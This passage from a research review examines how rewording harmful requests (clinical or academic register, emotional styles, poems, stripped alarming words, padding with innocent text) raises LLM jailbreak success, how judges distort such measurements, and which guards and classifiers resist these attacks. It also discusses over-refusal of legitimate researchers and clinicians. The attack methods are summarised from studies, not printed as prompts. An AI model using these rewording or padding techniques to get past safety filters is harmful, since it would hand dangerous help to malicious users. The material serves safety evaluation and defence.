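Two other studies from 2026 vary the user's claimed identity more carefully, but neither involves harmful requests. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) asks five models the same 50 medical questions as an anonymous user, a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher, and records the length of each answer. It does the same with 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and records whether each answer includes a warning. The same design with harmful requests could isolate the effect of a claimed profession on refusals. With harmless questions, a shorter answer or a missing warning may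 simply suit a physician better.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examines whether models accept false medical claims from users who present themselves as anything from a layperson to a physician. The evidence offered for the claim changes along with the claimed identity, since the layperson cites something they read online and the nurse cites clinical experience. Agreeing with a false medical claim can be dangerous, but it differs from helping someone who intends harm.

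### Stating a purpose

A user can also give a reason for asking without claiming any profession. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tests a small open medical model in roughly this way. Google's documentation says the model must not recommend specific doses or give definitive diagnoses, and should refuse unsafe requests. The paper tries to get around these limits by repeating a question, telling the model to override its rules, or appealing to authority. It argues that ordinary patients might do something similar without meaning to attack the model, for instance by mentioning an exam or what their doctor said.

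As the title indicates, simple changes were enough to get past this model's safeguards. Mentioning an exam gives the request a purpose and mentioning a doctor appeals to someone else's authority, but a user can do either without writing like a clinician. The forbidden answers also differ from those in most jailbreak studies, because a doctor may properly recommend a dose that a 4-billion-parameter model should not.

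Researchers could separate all these effects in one experiment by writing eight versions of each harmful request, in plain and clinical language, with and without a claimed profession, and with and without a stated purpose. Xie and colleagues' 440 requests would require 3,520 prompts, fewer than half of the 8,800 rewritten prompts in their benchmark. Human reviewers would also have to check that every version still asked for the same thing, which would probably take more work than running the models.

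## How much of the measured effect of style is due to style?

Studies of style in general seem to contradict one another. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles, such as angry, fearful and polite, and report that this raised attack success rates on 16 models by up to 57 percentage points. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed overtly alarming wording and report that the average success rate on one benchmark rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. But Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested 370 harmful requests in five forms on five models and found that no form was consistently more dangerous than the others.

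The studies count successes differently and change different things about a request. A higher success rate after restyling may come from the style, but it may also come from extra attempts, a change in what the request asks for, or mistakes in judging the answers, such as counting useless ones as successes.

### Eleven tries against one

Panda and Rai rewrote 512 requests from three collections in all 11 styles, once with fixed templates and once by having GPT-4.1 write more natural versions. The biggest gain was on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, where Llama 3.2 3B went from answering 7% of the originals to 64.5% with the natural rewrites.

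The paper also gives a success rate for each style, and these rates are much lower. The table compares them with the headline rates, with both averaged over the 16 models.

| Collection | Original requests | Headline rate, templates | Headline rate, natural rewrites | Single styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 20% | 29% | 3% to 7% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 45% | 49% | 10% to 13% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 20% | 36% | 2% to 14% |

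The headline rates most likely count a request as broken if any of the 11 styles broke it. They can't be averages over the styles, because on HarmBench the two headline rates average 28%, while the most effective single style reached only 14%. Panda and Rai don't state the rule, but they write that "at least one linguistic style" can get past safeguards where the original wording fails. They might instead have picked the best style for each model, which would also give the styled requests more chances than the originals.

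To see how much extra chances matter, suppose a model gives harmful help with 10 of 100 requests in each of three styles. If the same ten requests succeed every time, trying all three styles still produces ten successes. If the successes never overlap, it produces 30. If every try has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each style has a 10% chance of success, at least one of three independent tries succeeds about 27% of the time, although no single style does better than 10%. On HarmBench, single styles succeeded 7.4% of the time on average, so at least one of 11 independent tries would succeed 57% of the time. The actual headline rates are lower, presumably because some requests are easier than others in every style.

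It is fairer to compare one styled request with one original. On HarmBench, only three of the 11 styles beat the original wording, the best by about 3 points. On JailbreakHub, every style did much worse than the original. That collection comes from a study of jailbreaks circulating online, so rewriting may have spoiled tricks that the originals contained.

The polite or formal style is the closest of the 11 to academic prose, and its success rate was lower than the original's in all three collections. On HarmBench it was 7.8%. About 3.3% of requests got harmful help in the polite version but not in the original, and by subtraction, the reverse was true for about 6%.

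Panda and Rai used a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so asking the original question 11 times would probably have added few successes. Their headline rates therefore suggest that many refusals depend on the exact wording. To show that fear or politeness has an effect beyond that of rewording, they would also need a baseline of 11 neutral paraphrases.

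Other jailbreak research has the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from 392 responses per request and the second from one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

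Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 responses to each at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. Part of the 83% reflects weak test material, since the collection includes harmless questions such as how to use adult dating apps. But the original study used the same requests, so its jailbreaks may have added little to what repeated sampling achieves alone.

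Giving attacks the same number of tries can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request with one that uses a fictional scenario. On one model, rephrasing led by 32 points when it could produce up to 25 responses and the other attack produced one. When each could produce at most five, rephrasing trailed by 50 points.

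### Removing the alarming words

The number of tries doesn't explain Golchin and Wetter's result, because their jump to 87.5% came from a single rewrite of each request. (They also report rates of 90% to 100%, but these come from rewriting failed requests again and again.)

Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, first audited two popular collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-duplicates, with a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. At a looser cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with 84% of HarmBench's requests and 94% of a sample of school maths problems as large as AdvBench. A model that has learned to refuse one request will probably refuse its near-duplicates too, so counting them all makes the model look more thoroughly tested than it is.

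The audit also found that both collections overuse openly incriminating language, such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write like this. That seems plausible, but they compared the collections with maths problems, not with requests from real attackers.

They then removed the near-duplicates and tested ten models with and without the overt wording. Without that wording, the average success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. On a third collection, StrongREJECT, which they hadn't used to design the rewrites, it rose from 3.5% to 88.1%. On AdvBench, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 0% to 81%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 2% to 80%.

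But the rewrites also moved real situations into invented settings, so a model might answer either because the alarming words were gone or because the request no longer seemed to concern real people. The researchers didn't test the two changes separately.

GPT-5.1 wrote the rewrites and judged the answers, although Golchin and Wetter also compared its ratings with human ones. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer served the original harmful aim and would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments. GPT-5.1 rated at least 95% of each model's unsafe answers as practical. Either the answers really were practical or GPT-5.1 applied a loose standard for which adjustments were reasonable.

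Earlier experiments suggest that replacing a single alarming word has a much smaller effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in harmful prompts, models refused less often but gave harmful answers hardly more often. Karne found a much larger effect when whole requests only implied their aim. I think Golchin and Wetter's result shows that models can miss a harmful aim when a request presents it differently, but not how much of this is due to vocabulary.

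### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Most studies use another model to judge the answers. The judge is itself a harm classifier, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the models it is testing.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models and judged the answers in three ways. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model checked how specific and convincing the answers were. Those rates ranked it first and last, respectively, among the eight attacks. The researchers looked at 50 answers from one model, and 31 had just translated the request back into English.

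Judges that check for harmful content also disagree. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of those it flagged were harmful. Three general language models caught 6% to 65% of the harmful responses, and 81% to 94% of those they flagged were harmful. If half of a set of responses were harmful and the judges made mistakes at these rates, the measured success rate would be 58% with the classifier and between 3% and 40% with the language models.

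The study also added harmless framing to harmful responses without changing the harmful text. This changed the language models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. A judge might therefore miss the harm in an academic answer to an academic request, so judge errors can hide an effect of style as well as exaggerate one.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such errors distort the results. If a share α of answers is really harmful, the expected success rate is:

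reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it flags both harmful and harmless answers more often when they come from the second model, so it labels 46% of the first model's answers harmful and 60% of the second's. The same could happen with answers to two styles of request.

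Extra tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. When people checked 400 verdicts by Panda and Rai's judge, they found that it had wrongly flagged 1.5% of the answers. If these errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 11 harmless answers about 15% of the time. It also missed harmful answers in 6% of cases, which has the opposite effect. All 400 answers responded to original requests, so the check doesn't show how well the judge handled answers to styled requests.

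In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had called harmful. By the study's counts, they agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement, but it also says that the least harmful ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.) One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a fairly good judge had many chances to be wrong. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average, but the responses in this sample were probably harder to classify than usual because one judge had already called them all harmful.

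### The same requests in five forms

Zhou and colleagues designed their study to rule out most of these explanations. They compared each original request with a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. They prepared all the versions in advance, so every model received the same text. The study tests how sensitive models are to form in general, since none of these versions is in a professional register.

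The table shows the share of the 370 requests that got harmful help. The last column comes from a separate test with 250 harmless prompts, and shows how many of them the model answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form.

| Model | Original | Other forms | At least one of five forms | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 16.8% | 6% |
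| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 12.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% to 14.3% | 27.8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 25.1% | 18% |

Of the 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original, six were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. The one increase was for GPT-4o mini with Chinese translations. The study could easily have missed small effects, because each comparison depends only on the requests whose outcome changed, typically about 26.

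However, different forms worked for different requests. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in their original form but harmful help in at least one other form.

These results also come from several tries, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether repetition alone could explain them. They sent the original requests to two of the models five times at a temperature of 0. DeepSeek-V3's wording varied in 98% of the repeats, but neither model gave harmful help with any request it had previously handled safely. Repetition would probably matter more at the higher temperatures that chatbots often use.

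A judge compared each reworded request with the original to check whether the intent had changed. It found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions still asked for the same thing, but only 82% of the indirect versions did. Leaving out the changed requests lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for at least one form from 27.8% to 25.9% and did not change the rates for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3.

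The judge was a Claude model, and the study tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never graded a model from its own company. A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement on harmful help was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was above 0.8 in English, Chinese and the mixture. A judge that did badly in Chinese would have made the translations look safer or more dangerous than they were.

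The judge also decided separately whether a model had refused and whether it had given useful harmful help. When the requests were translated into Chinese, the share that got harmful help from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 14.9% to 7.8%, even though the model's refusal rate also fell, from 71% to 59%. A study that counted every non-refusal as harmful would have wrongly concluded that translation made the model less safe.

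Between 6% and 18% of the harmless prompts also switched from an answer to a refusal in at least one form, about as often as harmful requests switched to harmful help. The two sets of prompts covered different topics, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes a model's decisions less predictable without necessarily making it more permissive.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording gives an "optimistic" picture of safety. This is true if attackers are willing to try several forms. On average, testing one form found only 53% of the requests that were answered in at least one of the five forms, and testing three found 85%. But an attacker who picked one form at random would do no better than with the original on most of these models. For three models, the average rate across the five forms was lower than the rate for the original.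 One of these was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of about 10% compared with 15% for the original.

### Why did poetry work so well?

Some changes of form have had much larger effects, even with a single attempt. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into poems (*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*). Across 25 models, the average success rate rose from 8% to 43%.

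| Provider | Original prompts | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |

One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer harmful answers to the poems than to the original prompts, although the paper's title calls the method universal. The poems increased harmful answers only slightly in most other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These differences between providers suggest that training can prevent much of the effect, although the study doesn't show which training methods are responsible.

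Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, which succeeded 62% of the time. They don't report results for prose versions of these poems, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse added. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, used 20 pairs of poems and prose requests on the same four subjects. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose requests. The verse may have contributed little to the poems' success in that study, though 20 pairs are too few to rule out a real effect.

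On the larger set of 1,200 converted prompts, the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that were unsafe rose from 10% to 47%, so the form or something that changed with it clearly mattered. The poems averaged 3.3 times the length of the prose. According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, the conversion instructions also asked the rewriting model to disguise the request and seek practical guidance, which some of the original prompts may not have done. Bisconti and colleagues discarded poems that no longer fitted the original category of harm, which were fewer than 1% of the total, but a poem can ask for something different and still fit the same category.

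Their judges also counted an answer as unsafe if it agreed to a harmful request, even if it gave no useful instructions. The researchers checked the judges against human labels for 600 answers and describe the agreement as strong. The results are good evidence that the poems weakened refusals in many models, but weaker evidence of how much usable harmful help people could get.

To find out why the poems worked, Sorokoletova and colleagues added and removed individual poetic features in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. On average, changing one feature reversed the outcome in about 16% of cases. For five of the 30 poems, removing rhyme turned a harmful answer into a safe one, and adding rhyme to the prose produced seven new harmful answers. The researchers found that those seven resulted from changes in wording rather than from rhyme itself, because they had replaced alarming words with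 gentler ones to make the lines rhyme.

They then tested vocabulary by adding the harmful terms from the prose to the poems and removing them from the prose. This changed the outcomes, while swapping more neutral words did not. They conclude that poems work because they combine several stylistic irregularities and lack the words that models have learned to refuse. This conclusion fits Golchin and Wetter's result, but it rests on one model and a small sample, and they report no success rates for the vocabulary test.

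The model could also tell poetry from prose. A simple classifier identified the form with 98.5% accuracy from the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt. Within either form, the classifier correctly predicted whether the answer would be safe only about two-thirds of the time. The researchers infer that recognising an unusual style doesn't help the model recognise the harm, though parts of the model they didn't examine may contain information about harm.

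The group has since tried other literary and scholarly forms. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) report that five kinds of rewriting raised success rates on 31 models from 4% to between 37% and 65%. One kind uses administrative language and another uses old theological terms, both closer to professional registers than poetry is. But every version also gives the model a second task, such as interpreting a text, so the benchmark can't show how much the style contributes. An earlier paper in this line of work, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), treats an unfamiliar style and a competing task as separate reasons for a safeguard to fail, and says both probably play a role in practice.

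If the loss of alarming words explains much of poetry's effect, it may matter for academic and clinical language too. Both often replace everyday words with technical ones, so a request can lose its most alarming words without the sender trying to hide anything. That might be why, in Xie and colleagues' tests, technical terms got more harmful requests answered while slang made little difference, though they didn't check which words had changed.

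## Which defences work without turning away researchers and clinicians?

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 professional-sounding requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of the people it stops had a legitimate reason to ask. In general, if a share m of requests is malicious, and the filter catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others:

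share of flags that are correct = c × m / (c × m + f × (1 − m))

Catching all 100 malicious requests would hardly help, because about 99% of the flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would make 16% of the flags correct, and cutting it to 0.01% would make about half correct. When attackers are this rare, a filter needs either a very low false positive rate or a second check before it refuses anyone.

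Anthropic's classifiers, which assess each answer together with the request, have the best evidence of any defence. They refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. But Anthropic tested them only against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biologists and chemists also probably get refused much more often than the average user. Most other defences fix a narrower fault, such as sensitivity to padding.

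### How often do guards stop harmless requests?

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), for example, one model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Researchers often measure over-refusal with two sets of harmless prompts. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2024), has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), has about 80,000 AI-written prompts, including roughly 1,000 especially hard ones.

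In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tested five open guards on harmful and harmless prompts from several collections. The harmless prompts included some from XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Guard | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.8% | 72.0% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 12.0% | 43.5% |
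| Llama Guard 3 1B | 15.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 27.8% | 10.7% |

Every guard that missed fewer harmful prompts also flagged more harmless ones, so switching guards mostly replaces one kind of mistake with the other. The false positive rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer prompts chosen to confuse a guard.

A low false-positive rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built a harm detector that caused no extra refusals on XSTest prompts, but they had trained it on similar prompts. On OR-Bench's hard subset, it flagged 21% of harmless prompts.

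These benchmarks also mostly test whether a model misreads an innocent question. A toxicologist's question may actually be about poisons, so a good score on XSTest is weak evidence of how a model will treat it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its top model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. The company still barred dual-use work, which can be used for good or harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change therefore helped many biologists but did less for the specialists whose ordinary work most resembles misuse.

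### Training models on reasons for refusing

Part of the problem comes from the refusals in the training data, which often start with a stock apology and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim suspected that the apology teaches a model to react to surface cues. Unlike the explanation, which varies with the request, the apology is nearly the same for every harmful prompt, so the model can learn to associate it with whatever words those prompts share.

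They trained several models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety responses were written. The table shows how many prompts two of these models answered. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Model | Safety responses in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Apology and reasons | 39% | 2% and 2% |
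| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% and 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Apology and reasons | 49% | 1% and 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Reasons only | 75% | 4% and 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Reasons that name the requested act | 83% | 6% and 8% |

Removing the apology led to answers for many more safe prompts, but also to a few more harmful answers. On four collections of jailbreak-style prompts, training on the reasons alone did no worse than training on the apology and the reasons together. When legitimate users vastly outnumber attackers, removing the apology looks worthwhile for questions about medicines or household chemicals. It looks less so for questions about weapons, where a single detailed answer could do great damage.

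Broader training examples can also stop a detector from treating a request's format as evidence of harm. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector at first flagged 78% of harmless prompts placed inside a jailbreak template. After they added such prompts to the training data as harmless examples, it flagged none of them and still caught every harmful prompt in the test. The same approach might work for clinical shorthand if developers included both harmless and harmful requests written in it. However, at one of the two places where Bosco and Srinivasan read the activations of a model called Zamba2, the retrained detector still flagged every harmless prompt in a template.

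Another approach makes the guard consider an innocent reading before it classifies a prompt. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained an 8-billion-parameter guard to write the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, and compare the two. If the guard judges the prompt unsafe, it also lists the phrases it relied on, which would help a refused researcher see what went wrong. Islam and colleagues report that the guard beat existing ones on three benchmarks. Writing out both cases takes extra computing time on every request. The method also can't settle requests that are innocent or harmful depending on who is asking.

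### Padding and the most harmful part

Some harm detectors give each word or word fragment a score and average the scores. Adding innocent text lowers the average without removing the harmful request, as in a good-word attack. Suppose a harmful sentence scores 8, each innocent sentence scores −4, and the detector flags anything above 0. Adding one innocent sentence lowers the average to 2, and adding three lowers it to −1, so the request gets through.

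Bosco and Srinivasan saw this happen with a detector that uses the internal activations of Falcon-Mamba, an open model. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with two added sentences, 19% with four, 67% with six and 90% with eight.

Much of the fault lay in the threshold. Padding had lowered the typical harmful prompt's score from about 8 to −4, but ordinary harmless prompts scored about −24. When Bosco and Srinivasan set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught every padded request, even with 256 added sentences. An attacker might still find text with scores low enough to drag the average below the new threshold, so they also changed how the detector combines the scores:

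score = Σ wₜ × sₜ, where wₜ = exp(τ × sₜ) / Σₖ exp(τ × sₖ)

Here sₜ is the score of one piece of text, wₜ is its weight, and τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. In the invented example with τ = 1, the harmful sentence gets about 160,000 times the weight of each innocent one. Adding 256 innocent sentences lowers the total only from 8 to 7.98.

Bosco and Srinivasan then simulated an attacker who tuned the added text to evade the detector. The averaging detector with its old threshold went from catching every harmful prompt to catching none. The weighted detector caught them all, even when the attacker tuned the text against it directly. Bosco and Srinivasan say their test excludes only attackers who change the request by rewriting the harmful content. A register shift rewrites the content without changing the request, so the weighted detector protects against padding but may not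 protect against academic or clinical wording.

Kanwat built a similar rule into a guard's training. An unchanged copy of the guard scored each segment of a text, and the new guard learned to score the whole text at least as high as its highest-scoring segment. Multiple-instance spam filters use the same logic, flagging a whole message if one part is bad. Kanwat tested the guard on attacks that add text to make it judge a harmless decoy instead of the request. The attacks' success rate fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, including on kinds of attack not covered in training. The guard became at most slightly worse at telling harmful from harmless in ordinary texts.

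An attacker who could see the new guard's scores still got past it on 47 of 50 requests. For 26 of those 47, adding ordinary harmless text was enough. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a guard will stop attackers who can search for new ones.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that protects AI email agents from instructions hidden in messages. Here too, padding an attack with random harmless emails did not help it get through, but repeating words chosen for their weights in the detector helped a lot. The detector also compares the user's request, the email and the agent's actions, which made it less dependent on wording. When the researchers replaced three telltale strings in 500 attacks, the share it caught fell from 92.8% to 91.6%, while the share caught by a detector that used only the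 text and some fixed rules fell from 82.4% to 55.4%.

Judging a text by its worst segment can lead a guard to wrongly refuse long documents. If a guard wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent segments, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag nearly 10% of innocent documents with 100 segments. A researcher who pastes in a whole paper, or a doctor who pastes in a long patient record, would be refused much more often than someone who asks a short question. A single average false positive rate could hide this problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies detectors that take the highest score over stretches of text, measures false positives separately on long texts from ordinary traffic and on harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for attacks.

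### Rewriting requests in a neutral style

If style can mislead a model, a provider could remove the style from a request before the model receives it. Panda and Rai tested this by having GPT-4.1 rewrite their styled requests in neutral language without changing the meaning. The table gives average success rates over their 16 models. The last column shows the average for a single style without neutralisation.

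| Collection | Original requests | Styled requests | Styled, then neutralised | Average single style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 8% | 5% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 6% | 11% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 11% | 7% |

The large improvement may partly reflect a difference in how tries were counted before and after neutralisation. The rates for styled requests most likely count a success if any of the 11 styles worked. Panda and Rai don't say whether the neutralised rates do too. If they do, neutralising removes most of the benefit of trying many styles, perhaps because all 11 versions become nearly the same sentence. If they count only one try, the fair comparison is with the last column, and neutralising helped only on JailbreakHub.

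Panda and Rai acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) simulates such an attacker, who paraphrases part of a prompt and uses the detector's verdict to choose the next paraphrase. In one test with this attacker, the paper's own detector did best and another detector came second, while three others failed to detect the harmful prompts.

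Panda and Rai also don't report what neutralising does to harmless requests. A rewriting model could expand a clinician's abbreviation wrongly or drop an important detail, and every request needs an extra model call. Because the rewrite has to preserve the meaning, it will probably leave indirect requests indirect, and Karne found that these often get past both models and guards.

### Checking the answer together with the request

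An answer that is useful for causing harm has to contain the harmful information, however the request is worded. A filter that checks answers can therefore catch some harmful requests that sound innocent, and allow suspicious-sounding questions whose answers are harmless. Surface wording can mislead these filters too. For example, they may treat a refusal as proof that the answer is safe, a fault that Feng and colleagues largely fixed for the refusals they tested.

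Sharma and colleagues introduced Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, it permits help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from these rules, so it can add harmless professional requests that resemble prohibited ones without waiting for users to send them.

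The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Its main weakness was that the second classifier received only the answer. Attackers got the model to replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so the answer looked harmless without the request that explained the substitution.

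Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this with a classifier that judges the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. It cost 50% more to run, so they looked for cheaper versions. They paid people to find ways past each version, and counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about weapons.

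| Version | Computing cost, compared with the first | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer judged separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

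In the last version, a probe checks every exchange using activations that Claude already computes. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and refusal depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe can be overcautious because flagged exchanges only get a second check, and more than 99% of them still go through. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

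The probe also has some protection against padding because it smooths its score over a short stretch of text. Innocent passages elsewhere have little effect on the score, and a single odd word isn't enough to trigger the probe. Anthropic argues that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. That may be true of this probe, but Bosco and Srinivasan's simulated attacker completely defeated a probe that averaged over the whole prompt.

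Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, the fall is about a third, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for their own build of the older design. The final version also refused slightly more queries than the two before it. Its probe may be partly responsible, since in an earlier test a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

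The differences in attack rates are also uncertain. Testers of the final version found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the second or third version, they would have found about two, so the results don't show that the final version is harder to attack successfully than those. There is better evidence that all three are harder to attack successfully than the first version. However, experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find attacks on the third version that worked on all the questions.

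Attackers in these tests could presumably write in any register, so professional language alone probably doesn't get all eight answers from the system. But a rewording that got only one or two would not have counted as serious, and that could be all a real attacker needs.

The overall refusal rate can understate how often professionals are refused. Suppose 1 query in 200 concerns sensitive biology or chemistry, and nearly all refusals fall on those queries. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% then means a rate of about 10% on those queries. Anthropic could measure this by reporting refusal rates by topic.

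Other companies also check in stages. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a specialised AI chip, describes how OpenAI uses small classifiers to select conversations for its slower Safety Reasoner to assess. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first check for biological risks determines only whether the conversation is about biology. That sends every biologist to the second check, so a biologist's experience depends almost entirely on the quality of that check. OpenAI also sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in parallel to avoid slowing down replies. A verdict that arrives after the reply can't stop it, but can still inform a decision about the account.

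### Verified access and account monitoring

A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question and need the same answer. No check of the text can tell them apart, so the provider needs evidence about the person or organisation. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. OpenAI had already announced special access for vetted life-science researchers in its 2025 GPT-5 system card.

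Verification can greatly reduce false flags. Suppose that in the opening example, 90% of the false flags fall on people who can prove their profession, and the provider exempts them from the filter. False flags then drop from 9,999 to about 1,000, and the share of flags that are correct rises from under 1% to nearly 9%. If attackers manage to send 5 of their 100 requests from verified accounts, the filter catches about 90 instead of 95.

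Losing those five matters more for some subjects than for others. A provider can keep a few requests off limits even for verified users, since hardly any clinician needs instructions for making a nerve agent. Verification, like sender authentication in email, shows who is responsible for a message but not whether the message is harmless.

Monitoring accounts over time gives the provider more evidence than any single request does. Suppose each of a million users sends three requests, and 100 of the users are malicious. If the same filter's mistakes on legitimate users are random, about 300 legitimate users and 14 malicious ones will get exactly two flags, so a user with two flags has about a 4% chance of being malicious. Only about one legitimate user will get three flags, compared with 86 malicious ones, so three flags raise the chance to 99%.

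But false flags aren't random. If they all fall on the same 1% of legitimate users, because those users work on poisons or viruses, those users will collect three flags as reliably as attackers do. A user with three flags then has only about a 1% chance of being malicious. A provider that only counted flags would therefore suspend the researchers it should keep. It has to look for other signs, such as attempts to hide what a request is about or questions that don't fit the stated project.

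### Privacy, exclusion and stolen credentials

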